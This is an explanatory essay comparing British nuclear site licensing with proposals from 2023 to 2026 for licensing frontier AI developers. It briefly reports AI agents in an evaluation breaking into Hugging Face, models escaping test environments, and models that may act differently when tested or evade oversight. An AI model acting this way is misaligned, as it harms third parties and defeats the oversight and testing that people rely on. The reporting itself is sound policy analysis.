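# Nuclear site licensing as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

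## How a British nuclear site licence works

A company needs a nuclear site licence before it can build or run a nuclear installation on a particular site in Great Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the statutory regulator since 2014, grants the licence and attaches 36 standard conditions to it. Most of the conditions set a required result and leave the licensee to write its own procedures for achieving it. ONR judges whether the procedures are good enough, inspects to check whether staff follow them, and can require its consent before work goes ahead.

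People often call for artificial intelligence to be regulated like nuclear power, but nobody appears to have published a version of the British nuclear site licence conditions adapted to frontier AI developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Whether such a licence would suit them depends on how the nuclear licence works in practice and on what these companies do when they train and release a model.

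### Who needs a licence and who may hold one

Britain has licensed nuclear sites since the early 1960s. Under section 1 of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor, or any other installation of a listed kind, on a site without a current licence for that site. The listed kinds include plants that make fuel from enriched uranium, reprocess spent fuel or store radioactive matter in bulk. Breaking the ban is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison in England and Wales. Parliament defined the ban's scope by technology and has since adjusted it. The ban does not cover reactors that form part of a ship or other vehicle, and since September 2024 it has not covered fusion plants.

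*Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR's guide for applicants, maps about three dozen licensed sites. They include working power stations, the Sellafield complex in Cumbria, submarine yards, nuclear weapons factories, a GE Healthcare site at Amersham and more than a dozen retired sites now run by a clean-up company. Nearly all of them have the same standard licence conditions, with small variations for defence sites. It would be hard to apply one set of conditions to such different sites if it specified engineering details.

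Only a body corporate, usually a company, can hold a licence. The holder cannot transfer it, so a new operator must apply for its own. If the applicant belongs to a larger group, it must show ONR that it will be the "controlling mind" on the site, with its own authority over safety, even if the parent funds it. ONR also requires a licensee to report any change of 5% or more in its ownership within ten days of learning of it.

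Before it grants a licence, ONR must satisfy itself that the applicant has the organisation and procedures to manage nuclear safety and comply with the conditions. It also wants evidence that the site is suitable and that the applicant will control the land for long enough. For a power reactor, which operates for decades and then takes decades to dismantle, that may mean several hundred years. The government checks the applicant's finances and insurance. Insurance matters because the Act makes operators strictly liable for nuclear damage, which means victims do not have to prove fault. They can claim up to 30 years after the event. The applicant pays ONR's costs throughout.

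Much of this assessment concerns the company. ONR expects a licensee to employ enough people who understand the plant to specify, supervise and check its contractors' work, which the industry calls being an "intelligent customer". It may ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant runs its procedures as if it already held the licence while ONR observes how well they work. ONR will not license a new power station unless the design meets British standards, but the detailed report that justifies construction can come after the licence. By granting a licence, ONR therefore accepts that a competent organisation is in charge of a suitable site. It decides later, step by step, whether that organisation may pour concrete, bring in fuel and start the reactor.

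ONR's Chief Nuclear Inspector makes the decision after consulting the relevant environment agency. A rejected applicant has no statutory right of appeal, though it can ask ONR to review the process or ask a court for judicial review. The licence has no expiry date. ONR can revoke it at any time, but even then the company normally remains responsible until ONR gives written notice that nothing on the site still poses a radiation danger. Parts of the process may soon change. A government task force recommended wide reforms in November 2025, and according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the regulators have since told ministers how they will speed up licensing.

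### What the 36 conditions cover

Parliament wrote the ban, and section 4 of the Act obliges ONR to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. ONR can vary or revoke these conditions at any time without new legislation. It prints the standard text in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a 24-page booklet for inspectors that lists the 36 conditions in numerical order. They can be grouped roughly by purpose as follows.

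| Purpose | Conditions | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and control of the site | 1–5, 8, 9, 16 | Keep intruders out, stay in control of the land, control nuclear material coming in and going out, warn people on site of the hazards |
| People and organisation | 10, 12, 13, 17, 26, 36 | Train and supervise staff, consult a safety committee, keep enough money and people, control reorganisations |
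| Records and the safety case | 6, 14, 15, 25 | Justify safety in writing, review the justification periodically, keep the evidence |
| Building and changing plant | 19–22 | Control construction, design changes, commissioning, modifications and experiments |
| Running plant | 23, 24, 27–31 | Stay within operating limits, follow written instructions, maintain and test equipment, shut down when ONR directs |
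| Incidents, radiation, waste and closure | 7, 11, 18, 32–35 | Report and investigate incidents, rehearse for emergencies, track radiation doses, contain waste, decommission |

A few of the conditions are exact. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. The licensee must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, and if it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR why. Condition 6 sets a default of 30 years for keeping documents. Because a corporate reorganisation could be a hazard, Condition 36 requires the licensee to classify any change to its structure or resources by its effect on safety, and ONR can order the licensee to halt the change.

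Most conditions set a goal, usually by requiring the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for something, such as training staff, dealing with emergencies or controlling waste. That exact phrase appears in 18 of the 36 conditions, and close variants appear in three more. A company can break such a condition by writing a poor procedure or by not following a good one.

The handbook does not define "adequate". ONR's inspectors decide what is adequate, using long internal guides, and a court decides if ONR prosecutes. Two standard paragraphs usually follow the formula. The first requires the licensee to submit any part of its arrangements to ONR for approval if ONR asks. The second prohibits the licensee from altering an approved part until ONR has approved the alteration. ONR can therefore choose, subject by subject, whether the company may change a procedure on its own or needs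 approval first.

### One condition from duty to enforcement

Condition 28, on maintenance, shows how an ordinary condition works. In one sentence, it requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for regular and systematic examination, inspection, maintenance and testing of all plant that may affect safety. It does not specify how often to test a pump or what counts as a worn seal.

The licensee turns that sentence into documents, mainly a plant maintenance schedule, which sets out the work each piece of safety equipment needs and the interval within which staff must do it. Condition 28 itself also requires qualified people to carry out each job, under a qualified supervisor and according to a written scheme. A supervisor who finds any sign that plant may be unsafe must tell the licensee at once, and the licensee must act, record the matter and investigate.

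In its inspection guide on the condition (LC 28), ONR treats failure to finish work within the interval set in the schedule as non-compliance, so the licensee has in effect written a rule that ONR can enforce against it. ONR could insist on approving the whole schedule, but at reactor sites it approves only the preface, a high-level part that sets, among other things, how long a reactor may run between shutdowns. The licensee can change the rest under its own procedures for controlling modifications.

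Inspectors check both the quality of the arrangements and whether people follow them. The guide lists 22 topics, and inspectors choose among them according to risk. They might check staffing levels, the backlog of overdue jobs, the calibration of test instruments or the precautions against counterfeit spare parts. They may also watch a job as it starts and talk to the people doing it. Throughout, they look for an auditable trail from the safety case to the maintenance requirement, and then to the written instruction in use on the day.

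An inspection may find only minor problems. After inspecting Hartlepool, an EDF nuclear power station in north-east England, ONR (2026) reported no major shortfalls in the evidence it had sampled. It gave advice on some minor gaps and raised a "regulatory issue", an item for follow-up, because the arrangements for overseeing the boundaries between systems fell slightly short.

The maintenance condition also led to formal enforcement at the same station. On 9 November 2025 a joint came apart on a system two technicians were working on, releasing pressurised hydraulic oil onto them. Both went to hospital as a precaution. There was no danger to the public or to nuclear safety, but "safety" in the licence covers anyone on or off the site. ONR concluded that EDF had not given the technicians the information they needed to work safely. It served an improvement notice, a legal order to fix a breach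 by a set date, under three paragraphs of condition 28 (ONR, 2026).

EDF had until 17 April 2026 to comply with the improvement notice, but ONR gave it a short extension because it had made progress (*Short extension to Hartlepool improvement notice*, 2026). ONR later announced that EDF had demonstrated suitable arrangements for this type of work (*EDF complies with improvement notice following pressurised hydraulic oil incident at Hartlepool*, 2026). Even at the enforcement stage, ONR was assessing whether EDF's own arrangements were good enough.

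Breaching a condition is also a criminal offence, which carries heavier penalties than the notice, again with up to two years in prison in England and Wales. The offence applies to both the licensee and any person with duties on the site who committed the breach, so an individual manager or technician can face charges alongside the company.

### Safety cases and reasonable practicability

The maintenance schedule and most of a licensee's other work depend on an earlier document, the safety case, which argues from evidence that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases in every phase of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning. A typical case identifies what could go wrong, explains which equipment and which human actions would prevent or contain it, and supports each claim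 with calculations, tests or operating experience. The licensee also takes its operating limits from the case.

A reactor's safety case develops in stages. The applicant first writes a report justifying the choice of site. A pre-construction report must be ready before the first structural concrete is poured, and further reports support commissioning, the arrival of fuel and the start of operation. Under condition 15, the licensee must then reassess its safety cases periodically, typically every ten years. A change to the safety case itself counts as a modification, so a company cannot quietly rewrite it to fit the plant it built.

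The licensee has to make the safety case, and ONR assesses it. In *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), its guidance for inspectors, ONR asks for submissions only after they have cleared the licensee's last internal committee. Inspectors may sometimes read a mature draft to save time, but they should hold back formal comments until the final submission arrives. If ONR helped to write the case, it would later have to judge its own work, and the licensee's internal reviewers might check the case less carefully.

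The legal test of whether a site is safe enough comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers often call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The classic interpretation, from the 1949 English appeal case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, is that an employer must reduce a risk unless the money, time and trouble of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

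In symbols, the company must adopt a safety measure that costs C and averts harm worth B unless C is greater than kB, where k is some number above 1. Because k is above 1, the test favours safety. If k were 3, for example, a safeguard that costs £2 million and averts £1 million of expected harm would be compulsory, while one that costs £5 million for the same benefit would not. The law sets no value for k, but people generally expect it to rise with the severity of the possible accident.

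Such arithmetic is only part of the judgement. ONR also compares the licensee's proposals with approved codes of practice, its own assessment principles and what it recognises as relevant good practice. Decades of reactor operation have given the nuclear industry plenty of good practice to compare with, but a novel technology has less, so the company and the regulator have to argue more from first principles.

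A company that has already built a plant can argue that a safer design, which would have been cheap at the drawing-board stage, is now too expensive to be reasonably practicable. ONR therefore sometimes requires a licensee to get its permission even for construction work that poses no radiation hazard, so that the licensee does not rule out safer options before anyone has examined them.

### How ONR gives and withholds permission

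The licence conditions give ONR six formal instruments for stepping in before a breach: consent, approval, direction, specification, agreement and notification. Goals and arrangements would be a weak form of control if ONR could only punish breaches after they happened. ONR must put each instrument in writing and can later revise or withdraw it.

A consent is permission to start or continue an activity. For example, if ONR has ordered a licensee to shut down a plant under condition 31, the licensee may not restart it without consent.

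Many paragraphs in the licence conditions apply only where "ONR so specifies", an act known as a specification. Condition 22, for example, requires a licensee to divide a modification into stages where appropriate. The licensee can normally move from one stage to the next without ONR's permission. Once ONR specifies that a modification needs its consent, each stage ends in a hold point, where work must stop until ONR allows it to continue.

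ONR's approvals apply more to documents than to activities. Once ONR has approved an emergency procedure, the preface to a maintenance schedule or the terms of reference of a safety committee, the licensee cannot change the text without new approval.

A direction is an order by which ONR can require a licensee to shut down a process, halt a modification or carry out a safety review by a certain date.

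A notification is a formal notice that triggers a duty. For example, "duly authorised persons" control and supervise operations that affect plant safety, and if ONR notifies a licensee that somebody is unfit to act as one, that person must stop acting in the role. ONR can also notify a licensee that it wants to see the safety case for a newly built plant, after which the licensee may not begin operating the plant without consent.

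An agreement relaxes a requirement. For example, ONR may agree to a longer gap between maintenance jobs, or to the temporary suspension of an operating rule it had approved.

ONR calls these its primary powers, because they come from the conditions and so from the Act. A licensee that ignores one commits an offence. ONR also finds them rather inflexible for everyday use, and often unnecessary, so it frequently relies on what it calls derived powers, which come from the licensee's own arrangements. For example, a company might commit in its procedure for plant changes not to begin work in the highest safety category until ONR has agreed. ONR can then control the work through that rule.

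Under derived powers, ONR most often uses an "agreement", which here means permission to begin rather than a concession, as it does in the licence conditions. For less hazardous work, an email or the minutes of a properly constituted meeting may release a hold point, if the licensee's arrangements provide for it. ONR can also take a safety submission "for information only", in which case the company simply proceeds. Inspectors choose between these routes based on the hazard, the novelty and complexity of the work, the margins of safety, the reliance on people doing the right thing, and the company's record. When ONR assesses a request, it typically advises the licensee to allow about three months.

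Derived powers have no statutory basis. ONR describes them as working-level administrative arrangements, and disregarding one does not in itself break the law. ONR would then, however, consider using a primary power or taking other enforcement action. A licensee that proceeds past an informal hold point therefore risks a legally binding direction, and this backing is the main difference between a derived power and a voluntary promise.

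### The American contrast

The United States has a more prescriptive tradition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies detailed federal regulations to all operators of a given type of reactor, and each operating licence includes technical specifications that the operator cannot change without a licence amendment. For example, a rule on emergency cooling from the 1970s requires that, in a hypothetical accident that drains the coolant, the calculated temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and oxidation must not penetrate more than 17% of the cladding's thickness. A British licensee would have to propose and defend such limits in its own safety case. Fixed numbers give operators certainty and make a breach easier to prove, but they also tie the rule to a particular technology, in this case zirconium alloy cladding. The difference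 is one of degree. Since the 1990s the NRC's maintenance rule has let operators set their own performance goals for much of their equipment, which is fairly close to the approach of condition 28. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's regulations.

### The life of a frontier AI model

A frontier AI developer starts with pretraining, in which a very large neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text, code or other data in an enormous collection. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The product is a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file. The developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during the run and can test them before it ends.

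The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, ratings from people or other AI systems, and tasks with results that a computer can check, such as programming problems. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, or an agent that uses software tools to carry out long tasks. It can make the model much more capable, so the size of the original training run is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

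Testing overlaps with both stages. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or evades oversight. Other testers try to break the safeguards. Leading developers generally write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which set out which dangers they test for and what safeguards they then apply. Many also publish test results when they release a model. These results are weaker evidence than a pressure test on a valve, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and a better prompt or a new tool can later bring out abilities that the testers missed.

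Employees often use a model inside the company well before its public release. They have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This internal deployment can give a model access to the developer's computers, research and security systems before testing is complete. A developer may also keep using a model internally and never release it.

Developers release models in two main ways. Many keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface. They can then monitor use, block some requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Others publish the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model or retrain it, including to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

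Development continues after release. The company may issue a retrained version under a similar name, rewrite the instructions the model receives before each conversation, adjust its filters, connect it to new tools or allow it more computing time for each answer. Several of these changes alter what the model can do without changing its weights. In a nuclear reactor, a new kind of hazard begins at a recognisable moment, first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. ONR typically places a hold point there. For a frontier model, the equivalent moment could be a late checkpoint in training, the first day of internal use, the release, or an update months later.

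## The case for licensing frontier AI developers

A licensing law bans an activity but lets a regulator grant exceptions. Supporters of such a law for frontier AI accept that most models will do no great harm, but they think a few could do irreversible harm. They also think that developers gain from speed while other people bear much of the risk, and that a fine or lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late. They therefore want someone outside the company to approve dangerous steps in advance.

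Researchers, politicians and some AI executives have proposed licensing frontier AI developers since 2023. Their proposals differ on which step should need permission, and few borrow much from nuclear regulation beyond the comparison.

### Why permission should come first

By the time a regulator can prove that a frontier AI developer has committed a violation, the model may be in too many hands for a penalty to help, because a developer cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate after the fact. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers have no reliable way to stop people misusing a model once it is in use. Capabilities also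 spread through theft, publication or imitation.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the argument about incentives in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares making companies pay for accidents with regulating them in advance. Liability works well when the company understands the risk better than a regulator would and can pay for all the harm. It works badly when the harm could cost more than everything the company owns, or when victims are unlikely to win in court.

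Suppose that delaying a model for more safety work would cost its developer $2 billion and cut the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by one percentage point. The delay would avert $10 billion of expected harm, far more than it costs. But if the developer has only $100 billion to lose, the delay would save it just $1 billion in expected liability, so it would be better off releasing the model now. Competition makes waiting even more expensive, because a company that waits alone may lose its customers to a rival. A licensing law would require all developers to wait.

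Shavell's analysis also gives a reason against licensing, which is that developers know far more about their models than any government does. British nuclear law deals with the same problem by making the licensee write the safety case. It also keeps strict liability alongside the licence, so Parliament evidently did not see either as a substitute for the other.

American politicians tend to make the case by objecting to self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). She complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation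 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026).

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, compared AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. He welcomed the largest AI companies' own calls for regulation. He particularly liked the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside them, but wanted a law requiring such monitors at every company.

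David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and gave his reasons in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI grows more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" could not take enough care. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He wanted the companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

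As Constantin reports it, the essay recommends the habits of a nuclear operator and does not mention a licence. A company could adopt those habits voluntarily. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. In the same week it shelved the launch of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. That is evidence that a developer can choose to hold back a model. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and made the decision, and it could have launched Astra without breaking any licence.

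The case for licensing depends partly on how well a regulator could tell which models to stop. Suppose a model has probability q of causing a catastrophe if nobody checks it, a review has probability d of preventing that catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do H dollars of harm. Requiring prior permission is worthwhile if qdH is greater than D, the cost of reviewing and delaying the model, including the benefits lost when the regulator wrongly refuses a safe one. If H is $1 trillion, q is one in a thousand and d is one half, requiring permission is worthwhile as long as it costs less than $500 million per model. If the review would catch only one dangerous model in twenty, that limit falls to $50 million. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about licensing if they disagree about how good the tests are.

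Supporters of licensing can reply that the regulator does not have to find the danger itself. A licence requires the company to show that its plans are safe enough, whereas an ordinary ban requires the government to show that the company did something wrong. If the company's evidence is poor, the regulator refuses the licence. This makes a dangerous model less likely to get through, but it also means refusing more safe ones, so it raises D as well as d. How strict to be depends mainly on how bad and how permanent the worst outcome could be, so the case for licensing relies heavily on irreversibility.

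### The developer, the training run or the release

People use "licensing" to mean permission to operate as a developer, to train a particular model, or to release one. In each case, the regulator has different evidence available and can prevent different harms.

A developer licence depends on whether the organisation is fit to do the work. The regulator would assess its security, staff, finances and internal checks, much as ONR does before it licenses a nuclear site. The licence can cover everything the company does, including research and internal deployment, and the regulator can attach conditions to it or revoke it. But a competent company can still build a dangerous model, and the regulator can learn little about a model that does not yet exist by assessing the company.

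A training licence would require a company to get permission before starting a training run above a certain size. Of these licences, only this one can prevent a dangerous model from being created, and so from being stolen. Large runs are fairly easy to identify because they need so much computing power. However, the regulator would have to decide when it knew least about the model. It could examine the developer's plans, forecasts and security, but nobody can predict exactly what the finished model will do, especially after post-training.

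A release licence lets the regulator wait until there is a finished model to test. Regulators approve medicines and certify aircraft designs in this way. But by the time a model is ready for that test, its weights already exist, and employees may have used it for months. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a rule that covered only public release would not have applied to it. A release licence would also need a way to handle updates.

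A law could combine these licences. The British nuclear site licence is essentially a developer licence that lets ONR add hold points later, at construction, fuel loading and start-up. An AI regulator might similarly license the company once, then require consent for its largest training runs and for each new model's first internal use and release. The regulator could then assess the company before judging its models, and would not have to rely on a single decision made with incomplete evidence.

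### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

The idea of licensing AI developers became prominent on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He suggested a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. It was unusual for the head of a leading company to ask for his own industry to be licensed, and some critics suspected that he wanted to keep out smaller competitors.

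The following week Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post proposing an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable systems. The IAEA mainly checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It does not license power stations, so the comparison was more with arms control than with the regulation of nuclear operators.

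The subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licence would require programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. A developer licence with continuing conditions is fairly close to the nuclear model, but the framework did not describe the conditions in detail.

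Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious. They wanted governments to start with safety standards and with registration and reporting, so that regulators could see what developers were doing. They also discussed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. Like ONR, they used the term "permissioning". They cited aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents. They thought a licence was justified only for the most dangerous activities and might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023.

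A year later, Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a scheme of "approval regulation", in which a company may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on it. Developers of the largest projects would need approval before a very large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Salvador based the scheme on the American regulators of medicines and aviation. He expected difficulty in specifying what a model must show before deployment, in running experiments that give reliable answers, and in catching companies that deploy without permission. These are all reasons why d might be low.

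By then political priorities had begun to shift. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal government growing more worried about overregulation and international meetings moving from safety to investment and adoption. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, called for a national framework based on state safety laws and a broad plan for resilience. It also called for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. CSIS saw a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, which state transparency laws already require.

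Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, also calls for a plan that would use the test results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Congress could therefore see evidence from actual models before designing a permanent licence.

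### Permission without a licensing law

In June 2026 the US government began to control the release of frontier models without a licensing statute. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up what it called a voluntary framework for developers to share frontier models with the government for review. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. As Just Security pointed out, the administration could not lawfully have imposed either without a new law or existing statutory authority, and the order did not invoke any such authority.

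In practice the arrangement did not look voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing regime. Within weeks, the administration had withdrawn public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, over security fears. After that, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be available only to a small group of American companies, at the government's request.

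Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Fable decision "the worst version" of a licensing regime. Officials apparently acted on Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used no formal test or agreed threshold for danger, and they relied on export control laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. They acted after the release, which disrupted customers who already depended on the model. Because the government had a bad relationship with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

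The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two months later, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

A government that fears an AI model will look for some way to stop it, and without a licensing law, a company may have to satisfy standards it has never seen. A statute can require the government to publish its test, decide by a deadline and defend a refusal in court. This is probably the best new argument for a licensing law since 2023, and it does not depend on any particular estimate of the danger from AI. It is less persuasive to people who think the courts would strike down informal controls, or who expect a licensing agency to be just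 as arbitrary with more power. A statutory licence would also face its own constitutional objections.

### The proposals of late 2026

Congress became much more interested in the autumn. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

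Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on 7 October in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write measurable safety standards, and that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met them. The standards would address cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; and agents that escape from secure testing environments. Open-source models would have specialised standards. Because release would require an auditor's approval, the quality of the scheme would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

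*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a paper from November, relies on hazard levels and resident examiners. Hazard levels would let a regulator reserve its strictest checks for the most dangerous work, as ONR does when it decides which modifications need its consent. An examiner based at the company could learn about a problem before it appeared in a formal report.

By early December there were three substantial bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares: Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs, the Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer, and a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from the Democrat Lori Trahan. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ on whether a developer must wait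 for approval.

| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced AI models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What needs permission | Every release of a covered model | No general licence, but testing comes before internal or external deployment and the government can block release | No general licence, but the government can block dangerous models |
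| Who decides | Commerce Department regulator, with evaluations by independent verifiers | Commerce Secretary, with tests by government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Department, with evaluations by independent verifiers |
| On what test | The results of the evaluations | Federal safety standards, and whether the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Whether the model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards |
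| Appeal | Federal courts by default | Sponsors promise "due process"; federal courts by default | Federal courts by default |

Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, as a full licensing scheme. Under such a scheme, a company may not release its model if the regulator does nothing. If the government has only a power to block releases, the company may go ahead unless the government notices the danger and acts in time. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses both methods, through its consents and directions respectively.

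SAFE AI would not create a general licence, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. It covers internal deployment, so it could apply to a model that the developer never releases. CAISI could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the resources that go into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill combines prior checks with liability, as British nuclear law does.

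Timing is the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Some delay is hard to avoid because a regulator needs standards and qualified staff. Still, developers could release several generations of models in that time, and only an emergency order could stop them.

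FRONTIER relies most on the developers' own rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the original version on 23 July with four co-sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records equal numbers from each party. The bill came from a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that lawmakers took only seven weeks to turn part of that draft into a bill.

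The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises the July version of the Act, which would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights, incident response, and decisions about deployment and internal use. The framework would have to meet minimum federal requirements, and the developer would undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The duty to write and implement a framework closely resembles the British nuclear licensee's duty to "make and implement adequate arrangements", although the licensee generally does not have to publish its arrangements.

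According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, very large developers would also face continuing assessments by independent verification organisations. Congress would require these organisations, but not the developers, to hold a licence. The verifiers would assess whether a framework adequately reduced catastrophic risk, which is roughly the judgement ONR's inspectors make about a licensee's arrangements.

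The July bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* puts the threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models that evade the control of their developer or user, but excludes harm from information that was already public in much the same form. This test is more precise than "unsafe", but it would be hard to apply before an accident because someone would have to judge how likely and how imminent the harm was.

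The July bill would have overridden many state laws on AI risk, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift. Bipartisan support is weaker, however. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, and Maloy is the only Republican behind SAFE AI, which is still a discussion draft.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises "due process" under SAFE AI but does not describe an appeals procedure. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a company can generally ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's powers, though it will not normally repeat the technical assessment. Review may also take months, and in a fast-moving market the model could lose most of its value before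 the company wins its case. A licensing law could reduce that problem by setting a deadline for decisions and providing a fast route to court.

The choice of the Commerce Department matters too, because its main job is to promote American business, which could conflict with regulating AI developers. Critics of the US Atomic Energy Commission thought its jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted, and partly for that reason Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the new NRC. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed an independent AI security and regulatory agency, which would be closer to how Britain and America regulate nuclear power.

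### What the proposals take from nuclear practice

Robinson draws most directly on how nuclear plants operate, but he describes how a careful company should behave and does not say who should enforce this. OpenAI borrowed the idea of international inspection from the IAEA in its 2023 post. Anderljung and colleagues cited power generation as one precedent among several. Salvador took his gates from medicines and aviation. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill assigned the testing to the Department of Energy, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, but the department's experience with secret and dangerous technology differs from a system for licensing plants.

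Some provisions of the December bills resemble nuclear practice more than the proposals that invoke it, though Hashim and colleagues do not describe any of the bills in nuclear terms. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside companies, much as the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The bill's limits on capability growth are similar in form to a reactor's operating limits, although a reactor operator can derive its limits from well-understood physics. FRONTIER's duty to write and follow a safety framework is close to the British formula.

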